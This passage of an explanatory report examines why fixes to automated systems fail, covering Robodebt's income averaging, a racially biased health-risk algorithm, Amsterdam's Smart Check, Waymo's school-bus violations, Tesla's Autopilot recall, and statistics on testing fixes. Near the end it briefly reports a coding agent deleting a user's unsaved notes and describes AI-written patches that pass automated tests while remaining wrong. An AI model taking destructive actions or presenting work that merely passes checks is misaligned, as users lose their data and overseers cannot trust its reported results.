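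| Worker | Fortnightly pay, July to December | Fortnightly pay, January to June | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, casual | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Dishonest, steady job | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Dishonest, casual | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$2,600 |

Averaging gives the right answer for the worker with a steady job, but it bills the honest casual worker for money she doesn't owe and lets the dishonest one keep more than half of the overpayment. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), most recipients had irregular incomes, so the formula suited only a minority of the people assessed with it. Peter Whiteford, a professor who studied the scheme's data for the Commission, had warned about the error in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of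 mistaken robodebt debts*.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. The summary doesn't include the size of the differences, but the department should have measured them before going further. That same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the welfare legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with it because it based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

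A more accurate formula wouldn't have solved the legal problem. Suppose the department had trained a model to estimate fortnightly pay from a person's occupation, age and annual income. The estimates would probably have been closer on average, but the department would still have been demanding money based on a guess. In March 2017 a tribunal found averaging unlawful because it provided too little evidence for a debt. Averaging could be lawful if other evidence supported it, such as the person confirming that they had a regular income.

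### Better letters, the same averaging

Complaints rose sharply at the end of 2016. The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the online system between November and January. In January 2017 the department analysed its own complaints and found that the first letter confused people, who didn't know what to do next and were calling the wrong team. The letters had indeed left out the compliance helpline's number and asked people to "confirm" their income. Many saw that the annual figure was correct and confirmed it, without realising that the software would spread it evenly over the year.

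The department added the phone number, sent letters by registered post and gave people 28 days to reply instead of 21. It made the website easier to log in to and tested a new design with 26 users. It also stopped automatically adding a 10% recovery fee to the debts of people who responded, and required a member of staff to take a step before the software could calculate a debt by averaging.

These changes made it easier for people to correct the department's figures, but helped much less if someone no longer had payslips from five years earlier or their employer had closed. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms H, received a bill for A$5,874.53 because tax records showed her working for a whole year at a business she had left in November 2010. When she asked Centrelink to contact the employer, staff told her that was her responsibility. Centrelink had already contacted the employer in December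 2010 and confirmed the date she left. It eventually reduced the debt to zero.

Glenn describes six complaints in which the original debt was more than A$1,000 and staff later recalculated it. Recalculation cut the six debts from a total of A$20,597 to A$1,717, or by 92%. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so these cases are weak evidence about the average debt. But they were a strong reason to recalculate a random sample.

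The department had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low. Glenn suggested testing a sizeable sample and recommended that the department consider how to avoid recovering too much. But his report accepted the debts as accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department). This is a weak standard, because the department had stopped collecting the information it needed. Most of the eight recommendations concerned letters, the website, evidence and support. Two asked the department to explain averaging and warn people that averaging could make their debt less accurate.

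The Ombudsman's office also lacked important legal advice from 2014, which the Department of Social Services initially withheld and later sent with a false explanation, according to the summary of the Royal Commission's report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by omitting the advice from the department's first response. The Royal Commission still criticised the Ombudsman's office for not addressing the law clearly. It found that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good" because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism, according to a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

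Between February and August 2017, the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but hadn't completed a review. The suspension could have been the start of a proper repair, but the department resumed averaging, which contributed to between 52% and 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years.

In a follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. The Ombudsman had removed a section on whether the scheme was lawful from a draft after the head of the Department of Human Services insisted that the legal position was "not uncertain". The department could therefore carry out much of what was recommended without correcting the main fault. The new letters did little to fix the problem for people whose income it averaged.

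Some staff working on the letters probably misdiagnosed the problem as poor communication, but the Royal Commission found that several senior officials knew about the legal doubts and concealed them.

### The cost of continuing

Most of the reviews came after the department started improving its letters. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews under the first online system and 928,751 under its two successors, so about 81% began after the complaints of late 2016.

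The share of letters that led to no debt also rose, from about 20% to 48% under the first successor. Better forms may have helped more people correct their figures. The department may also have worked through the most suspicious cases first and then written to more people who owed nothing.

The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop basing debts solely on averaged income. By then the scheme had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report. The department had pursued some 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme had cost the government A$971 million, including the cost of setting it up and running it, according to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten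 MP*, in which Shorten, the minister responsible for government services in 2023, quoted the figure.

The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The people affected received about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022, but lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026, in addition to the refunds and earlier payments. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, who would receive an average of A$3,800 each. The claimants' lawyers expect to make fixed payments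 between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would be especially useful for finding bad rules. An outsider who had seen the averaging formula could have worked through the casual worker's case in a few minutes without seeing anyone's records.

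### A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for the extra help.

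The score didn't use race, and it predicted the cost of a patient's future care, as it was supposed to. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. A team that checked only the cost predictions would have found no serious bias.

The researchers then compared the scores with the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. Near the cutoff for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. This gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Many Black patients had more difficulty getting to a doctor, and doctors may also have treated them differently.

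Two patients may each have four chronic illnesses, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other $8,200. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still rank the first patient higher. More data or a more powerful model wouldn't correct this, because the model would learn the unequal spending pattern more precisely.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff to 46.5%.

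That figure shows the size of the gap, but a working model can't easily match it. To test a practical fix, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets.

| Target of the new model | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the model selected. That group also accounted for more of the hospital's chronic illness but less of its spending. The hospital therefore had to decide whether to help the sickest patients or the most expensive ones, which it couldn't resolve by improving the model's accuracy.

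The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The researchers diagnosed the failure correctly. They identified the faulty target, showed why it disadvantaged Black patients and measured the effect of changing it. However, a count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. It misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people who get less care, and it doesn't measure how much the programme would help a particular patient. The 84% reduction also came from recorded data, so it doesn't show how many patients became healthier.

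### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which new welfare applications needed closer examination, and tried to prevent bias before introducing it. The city hoped to catch mistakes early and investigate fewer people unnecessarily. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model in June 2025.

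Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier applications. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's background. They chose a model whose calculations people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. A caseworker would still investigate any application it flagged.

In tests, the first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Leaving out nationality hadn't removed the bias, because other information can be related to it. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

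In an invented set of 1,000 investigations, caseworkers found problems in 50% of the non-Dutch cases and 30% of the Dutch ones, or 38% overall. A common version of this method weights the cases so that both groups' rates become 38%.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch, problem found | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
| Non-Dutch, no problem | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| Dutch, problem found | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
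| Dutch, no problem | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |

A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to associate information related to nationality with a problem. The method seemed to work in Amsterdam. In tests after the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate.

In 2023 the city piloted the model on real applications. The bias returned, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the existing process and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project late that year.

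The published results don't show why the bias changed. The reweighting may have overcorrected. If part of the original difference between the groups was real, a model trained to ignore it would overestimate problems among Dutch applicants. The training data covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, and these people may have differed from ordinary applicants. Balancing the data by nationality also didn't ensure that the model would treat men and women equally.

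Chance could also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few errors in each group. For example, a model might wrongly flag 60 women and 45 men from groups of equal size. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven.

### Did the repair fail or did the testing work?

Critics can reasonably treat Smart Check as a warning about technical repairs. The city had followed much of the usual advice on responsible AI. It removed sensitive information, used a model that people could inspect, tested for bias and corrected what it found, but the model was still biased in real use. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project from the beginning. It objected to the rule as well as the model. It questioned whether the city should treat applicants as potential cheats at all, and reweighting could not have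 answered that objection.

The other reading is that the process worked, and that an unsuccessful model was an acceptable result of an experiment. The city set out what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of real applications and compared it with the city's caseworkers. When the model didn't do better than they did, the city stopped before making it a permanent part of the welfare system.

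Both readings are right about different things. The reweighting was a displacing fix, since it removed one bias and another appeared. Stopping was sound whatever caused the new bias, because the model also failed to reduce investigations or find problems more accurately. Still, the pilot couldn't settle the council's objection, which would have remained open even if the model had passed every test.

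In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services also ran a pilot, trying the Robodebt process on 2,600 people. About 60% didn't respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than the department had assumed. Under the new process, the department would use averaging to calculate the debts of people who didn't respond. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it, and the scheme went ahead.

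## Testing whether the fix worked

Amsterdam's pilot was useful because the city had decided in advance what the model had to achieve and was willing to stop when the model fell short. The same applies to testing any fix. A team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that improved.

### Planning the test

Before changing anything, the team writes down what the fix should change, what it should leave alone, and what result would make the team withdraw it. For the invented online shop's best fix, which removes the old help page and lets the order system check the date, the plan could look like this:

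| Measure | Original chatbot | Expected after the fix | Withdraw the fix if |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promises per week | 80 | Under 10 | More than 40 in the second week |
| Wrong refusals per week | 10 | About 10 | More than 20 in any week |
| Correct answers to 200 questions about delivery and sizes | 190 | About 190 | Fewer than 180 |

The weekly counts have to come from checking conversations against order records, not from complaints. The limits should allow for ordinary variation. If the true rate of wrong refusals stays at 10 a week, the count will exceed 20 by chance about once in 600 weeks. The plan should also name the person who will withdraw the fix, so that nobody has to argue about it if a limit is exceeded.

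Next, the team reproduces the failure by running the old version on saved conversations that went wrong. If the old version passes too, the new version's pass isn't evidence that the fix worked. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code had this weakness, because the caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Each case also needs several runs. Without any fix, a conversation that fails 30% of the time will pass a single run 70% of the time, but it will pass nine in a row only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹).

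The new version then has to pass the original cases and close variants. The shop could try purchases made 29, 30, 31 and 61 days ago, an order that arrived in two parcels, and a customer who keeps insisting. Somebody who didn't work on the fix should write these variants, because a fix can fit the known cases too closely, as Anthropic's training on imitation dilemmas did. The team also tests behaviour that the fix shouldn't affect.

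Even a good set of tests will miss things that real customers do, so the team releases the fix in stages. Suppose the shop first gives it to 5% of customers, or about 50 conversations a week. The original chatbot makes a false promise in 8% of conversations, so if the fix had changed nothing, a week without a false promise would happen only about 1.5% of the time (0.92⁵⁰). Such a week would be good evidence that the fix reduced false promises. But the original wrongly refuses only one customer in 100, and 50 conversations are too few to show whether that rate has doubled. The shop needs a larger stage to check that the fix hasn't made wrongful refusals more common.

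How long to monitor a fix depends on how long the failure takes to appear. Some customers wait two months for a refund before they complain, and OpenAI's goblin problem returned only with the next model.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a product fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

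After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 30 weeks of conversations at the shop. A smaller test is likely to miss a failure that remains. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases will find nothing about 90% of the time, and a test of 10,000 will find nothing 37% of the time.

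If one of the 30,000 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about one in 6,300, and the team needs around 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below one in 10,000. Comparing two versions takes even more trials, roughly 470,000 of each for an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has halved a failure rate of one in 10,000.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 300 conversations 100 times each is weaker evidence than running 30,000 different ones, because errors cluster on particular questions.

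A team needs far fewer trials if it knows where the failure occurs. Suppose the shop's chatbot makes a mistake in one conversation in 10,000, but only with customers who bought a gift card. If those customers account for one conversation in 100, the rate among them is one in 100, so 300 clean trials with them are enough. But if the diagnosis is wrong and the mistake also happens with other customers, those trials won't show that.

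### Regressions behind a better average

A fix can raise the average score and still break cases that used to work. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call a case a negative flip when the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases.

Suppose the shop tests two versions of its chatbot on the same 1,000 questions.

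| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The rise in right answers from 90% to 92% is less safe than it looks, because the negative flip rate is 4%. Half of the new version's 80 errors are on questions that the old version answered correctly. Another version could also reach 92% by correcting 20 old errors and breaking nothing. Customers and staff who rely on the old answers would notice the difference between these two versions.

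The table also shows how uncertain the improvement is. Only the 100 questions on which the versions differ help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about one time in 18.

If a product's answers vary between runs, some flips are noise. To measure the noise, the team can run the old version twice and count the questions it gets right the first time and wrong the second. If there are 25, most of the 40 negative flips may have nothing to do with the fix. The team should still read all 40, because even one about a dangerous product could be reason enough to hold the release. Yan and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers, also proposed preventing flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on examples the old one got right.

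### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus stopped on a two-lane road without a median.

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry in October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

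Austin, Texas, had much better records. Its school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a November 20, 2025 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five had happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

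Waymo gave its diagnosis in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA on December 10, 2025. The cars have a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a correction in stages between November 5 and 17.

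The dates weaken the district's evidence that the fix had failed, because some of the five cars may not have received it yet. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from November 14. Waymo's assurance was at least premature. Judging the fix by the later violations required knowing which software each car was running, and Waymo had that information.

A better reason to doubt the diagnosis came from Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin school district's buses and told School Transportation News that some cars hadn't stopped at all before reaching the bus. A fault that makes a waiting car move off too soon doesn't explain those violations well. At least seven of the 19 Austin violations also can't be among the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, though some of the seven may never have led to a citation.

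The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but didn't change them, because the remedy was the update Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the update was sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. The test lasted four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said.

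The test could offer little reassurance because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. If each car had approached a bus every five minutes, there would have been 96 trials. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3%. If the cars failed once in 2,000 encounters, the test would have missed the problem about 95% of the time. A day of testing like this is useful for recording how different buses look to the cars' sensors, but it can't show that a rare failure is gone.

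On December 19 a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. Further violations on January 12 and 14, 2026 brought the district's total to 23 or 24, depending on the report. Four or five of those came after the update, in roughly five weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected seven or eight, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four. The failure therefore continued after the update, but there were too few violations to tell whether it had become rarer.

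### The remote assistant's answer

In January, the NTSB began its own investigation of the Austin violations. Its preliminary findings on the January 12 violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe a different failure from the one in the recall.

The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo car drove on, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus.

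The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That goes too far, because the NTSB is still determining the probable cause. The assistant's wrong answer also needs explaining, since the assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or the question may have been confusingly worded. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the assistant's answer and the software's reliance on it.

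Each remedy assumed a different diagnosis:

| Remedy | Diagnosis it assumed | Violations it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Software update, November 2025 | Cars stop correctly, then calculate that they are blocking the bus | Cars that never stop; wrong answers from staff |
| Tests with buses and data on their lights, from December 2025 | Cars misread some lights and stop arms | Wrong answers from staff |
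| Keeping cars off the road at school hours, which Waymo refused | None; it limits harm whatever the cause | Any outside those hours |

None of these would correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant at other times of day. Retraining the assistants would be a weak remedy on the hospitals' scale of actions. A stronger one would keep the car stopped whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. The test also has to include the staff who answer the cars' questions, because a team could have run the corrected driving software through thousands of simulated buses and still missed this failure. In December NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance in detail in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

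### Waymo's position and the latest findings

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the Austin violations had involved a collision. He also said Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In February he told a Senate committee that Waymo had already made many software changes and was collecting data with the district on different lighting patterns, according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*.

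Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disputes the comparison with human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's record of illegally passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than people's.

The disagreement depends on Waymo's share of all encounters between vehicles and stopped school buses in Austin, which neither side gives. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year, or nearly 200 in a school week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week made up just under 0.8% of them. Waymo's cars were therefore better than other drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.8% of the encounters. That seems doubtful for a fleet of about 3,000 cars spread over several large cities. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped bus, which would help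 settle the disagreement.

Koopman also asks when a company should take its cars off the road. The district's request would have stopped Waymo's service for just over eight hours each school day. Koopman mentions less disruptive measures, such as putting a safety driver in the car or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Waymo has accepted similar limits for other faults. According to NHTSA, in 2026 it restricted service in bad weather while it developed a remedy for cars that drove into floodwater, and it restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. If Waymo had agreed in November 2025 to suspend service during school hours after, say, two violations by updated cars, everyone would have had a clear test of the fix.

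Another violation followed on March 25, 2026, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry into Waymo's school bus violations with a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the violations NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has kept the total number of violations confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

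The fact that most violations came after the update may make the fix look less effective than it was. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the time since the update includes about nine months of school. If NHTSA counted violations over that whole time, most could have come after the update even if the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters.

Waymo's claim covers about 20 weeks of school, from April to early November. By the 3/*n* rule, no violations in that time would mean a rate below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is a tenth of the old rate in Austin alone. But the claim is Waymo's own and concerns citations, which depend on a camera or a witness. Koopman points out that Atlanta's reports, unlike Austin's, relied on people witnessing the violations.

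The November update probably fixed only part of the problem. It corrected a real fault, but the car in the January 12 violation had stopped properly, then passed the bus for another reason. If violations have since become rare, the later changes are probably a large part of the reason, though Waymo made several and hasn't shown which helped.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already questioned a software remedy in this way. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, might not do enough to prevent misuse. Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road, and NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent the cars an update that made warnings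 more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, because updated cars had crashed and its own first tests of those cars had raised concerns. It soon cited 20 crashes that had happened since the remedy. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it.

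Waymo assumed that the fault was in its driving software, whereas Tesla assumed that drivers would pay attention if the car warned them more forcefully. On the hospitals' scale, warnings are a weak action, and suspending the feature is stronger because it doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation. Twenty crashes among two million cars aren't enough to tell whether the update helped, since even a remedy that prevented most crashes would leave some. NHTSA would need the miles driven with Autosteer before and after the update, and a separate count for owners who had switched on the optional part. Measuring how long drivers look away from the road with the old and new software would give an answer much sooner than waiting for crashes.

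## How often fixes fail: the available figures

No published study seems to have measured how often AI developers' fixes make a problem worse. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, probably came closest. They sorted the publicly reported responses to thousands of AI incidents into types, such as restrictions, lawsuits and denials. But they didn't check whether organisations did what they announced, and they left the question of whether it worked to later research.

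Researchers have measured failure rates for fixes to ordinary software and for code written by AI. These rates come from very different samples, and several combine ineffective fixes with displacing ones.

### What a direct measurement would have to count

To measure the rate directly, researchers would need a list of every failure and fix at a company over some period, including small fixes that nobody outside noticed. For each fix, they would measure the failure before and after the change and look for new failures. They would have to check real outputs, because complaints can mislead. A study based on complaints would record the invented shop's extra training on customer ratings, a deepening fix, as a modest success. The follow-up would also have to be long enough to include the next model, because some failures return only then, as OpenAI's goblins did.

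*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) provides partial, small-scale evidence on how often fixes fail. Three teams searched their own AI products for design faults that could make the products harder for some people to use. They found 83 and fixed 47. One team then had 69 people try either the old or the new version of its product. Whether the fixes appeared to help depended on what was measured. People with the new version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, but they were not significantly better at predicting its next move.

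Another option is to replay old failures, as *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) does for five past mistakes by coding agents, including one in which an agent deleted unsaved notes. For each mistake, the author made two copies of the project as it stood just before the fix, then added only the fix to one of them. Running the same task in both copies isolates the effect of the fix, though it won't reveal side effects on other tasks.

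The sample would also have to be large. If 10 of 200 fixes made the problem worse, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%.

### Fixes to ordinary software

The best evidence on conventional software comes from operating systems. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. This range combines fixes that left the old bug in place with fixes that created a new one.

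The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run. These bugs are intermittent, like the fault that made Anthropic's software drop the most likely token. Intermittent faults in AI products may be similarly hard to fix, but the study didn't include any.

Other researchers found that developers changed the code more than once for 22% to 33% of bugs in Mozilla's software and two parts of the programming tool Eclipse. Many of the first attempts were incomplete, but developers sometimes split a fix into several steps on purpose, so the share of failed first attempts must be lower than these figures.

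The clearest figure for displacing fixes comes from *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 1,542 changes that fixed regressions in Linux, meaning bugs in features that had worked before an earlier change. Of these fixes, 60 (3.9%) caused another regression. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't trace every bug to the change that caused it and counted only new bugs that were regressions.

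In one case, a fix for a crash on some Intel graphics chips caused a fault on another model, and the fix for that fault caused a third fault. The repairs took 290 days in total. The driver's main developer wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Within one Linux version, bugs in such chains took on average about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated bugs.

A failure rate also depends on how researchers count cases they can no longer observe. *Backstitch* (2026) followed 240 calls between a company's online services after engineers had repaired the information that links each call to the request that triggered it. Within 30 days, 15 of the 236 calls still visible had broken again, or 6.4%. By day 60 no more had broken, but 56 of the original 240 had disappeared from the records, so the rate among the remaining 184 was 8.2%.

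The 60-day failure rate would be 6.3% if all 56 missing calls had stayed fixed and 29.6% if all had broken. The rate also depends on which calls are counted, because all 15 breaks were in background work such as periodic tasks. None of the 82 calls that directly continued a user's request broke again within 30 days.

### Incidents in AI services

Chen, Yan and colleagues' study of Microsoft's incident records does not provide a similar rate for AI services. They included only incidents that staff had marked as mitigated or resolved, which excluded any that engineers were still working on after failed fixes. Their figures show which remedies staff used in incidents that ended, but not how often each remedy worked.

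In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Engineers took no action or only monitored the service in 48% of them, changed code or settings in 28% (44 incidents), and added computing capacity in about 10%. The researchers recorded only the first effective action for each incident, so the figures leave out any failed attempts that came before it.

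The study does include some measurements from before and after a fix. After engineers changed how the service handled long-running requests, one customer's timeout error rate fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers, but they chose this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about fixes in general.

Studies of cloud services more broadly have counted repeated incidents. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) found that 18.8% of incidents closely resembled an earlier one. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), a study of a Microsoft email service, found that 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. The second figure covers only incidents that recurred, so it doesn't mean that nearly every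 fix failed.

Incidents can also recur without a bad fix. The email study lists unresolved causes as one explanation for repeated incidents and dependence on an outside service that often breaks down as another. To calculate how often fixes fail, researchers would have to know what engineers changed after the first incident and whether the second had the same cause.

### Fixes written by AI

Researchers have much more data on fixes written by AI coding agents, largely because of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source programs. An agent receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The patch counts as a solution if it passes automated tests, although a patch can pass them and still be wrong.

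There is no single rate for how often fixes fail either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies but does not combine their results, because the studies examined different sets of patches and defined a correct patch differently.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on how strict the check is. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' own fix on some inputs. Some of those patches were wrong, but others may have been valid alternatives. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study found that 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct although they failed the developers' full set of tests.

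Stricter tests can also reject good work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 55 patches labelled as wrong, 52 of them because they failed an additional test. The problem description clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 of those 52 cases, didn't require it in 32, and was unclear in 14. The other 3 patches had failed no test. One reason for such cases, according to OpenAI, is that developers often write a test to confirm their particular change, so it can fail a patch that solves the problem in another way.

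*Decided or Open?* (2026) gives a range for the share of accepted patches that are wrong, because tests can refute a patch but can't prove it correct. Suppose 60 patches pass the original tests, and reviewers later confirm 35, refute 5 and can't decide about 20. The share that are wrong is then between 8% (5 of 60, if all the undecided patches are correct) and 42% (25 of 60, if none are). A leaderboard that counts every unrefuted patch as a success reports only the lower figure.

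People who maintain the programs are stricter still. The AI evaluator METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests.

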